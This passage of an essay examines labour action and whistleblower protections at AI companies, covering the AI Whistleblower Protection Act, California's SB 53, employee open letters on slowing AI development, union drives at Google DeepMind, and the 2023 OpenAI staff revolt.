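These resemble ordinary union demands about discipline and grievances. The letter did not cause OpenAI's retreat from its non-disparagement agreements, which had happened about two weeks earlier after Vox exposed them. But it helped put whistleblowers on legislators' agenda. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who report a serious danger to the public even if no law yet forbids what the company is doing. This matters because most whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and little about AI is illegal. Congress had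 not passed the bill by the end of November 2026.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for them. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect the contractors in Nairobi who label abusive text, although they may see a model's output before anyone in San Francisco does. The AFL-CIO also wants whistleblower protection, so a broader law would be an obvious joint project for the safety and labour movements.

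*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, had 1,171 signatures from AI companies' staff, compared with 13 for *A Right to Warn* in 2024. By September, both Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had endorsed the new statement's central idea of a coordinated slowdown. A union would not expect its employer to support its demands publicly. One reason for the different response to the two statements may be that *Pacing the Frontier* called for government action, which an employer could support without losing anything, whereas *A Right to Warn* called on the companies to give up a power over their staff.

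It is not obvious that such statements count as labour action. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and holds $2 million of her employer's shares. A 5% pay rise would bring her $20,000 a year, while a slowdown that took 10% off the share price would cost her $200,000. In a dispute about pay she has the interests of a worker, but in a dispute about pacing she has the interests of an owner. If she signs a demand for a slowdown, she is therefore probably acting against her own financial interest. (The exception is a slowdown that raises the share price by saving every company money, which is what David Sacks suspects.)

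American labour law protects employees, other than managers, who act together for "mutual aid or protection", however rich they are. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this can cover political appeals beyond a single workplace, but that the link to employees' interests may become too weak to count. A petition about retaliation would probably qualify, but one about human extinction might not, even though the signers presumably have an interest in preventing it.

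Organising at Google DeepMind looks more like conventional unionism. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of its London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to what Google might do with their work, because the company had just dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance and had contracts with the Israeli government. These employees turned to a union over a present harm, while colleagues worried about extinction mostly wrote open letters.

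Tech workers' leverage over their employers has varied. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons, which it kept in place for seven years. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests over its Israeli contract, and kept the contract. By then, large layoffs across the industry had made engineers easier to replace, and far fewer took part.

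AI employees made their greatest show of strength at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. A company whose value lies in its researchers cannot survive losing nearly all of them, so this was a strike threat with more leverage than all but a few unions have ever had. But the staff used it to restore Altman and remove directors who were supposed to put safety before profit. They were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him.

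Nobody has made a comparable threat in order to slow a company down. If half of a frontier developer's researchers refused to start the next training run, the company would probably have to negotiate, whatever Congress did. Researchers may not have this power for long, because the companies are trying to automate AI research. The more of their work models take over, the more easily a company could ignore a refusal.
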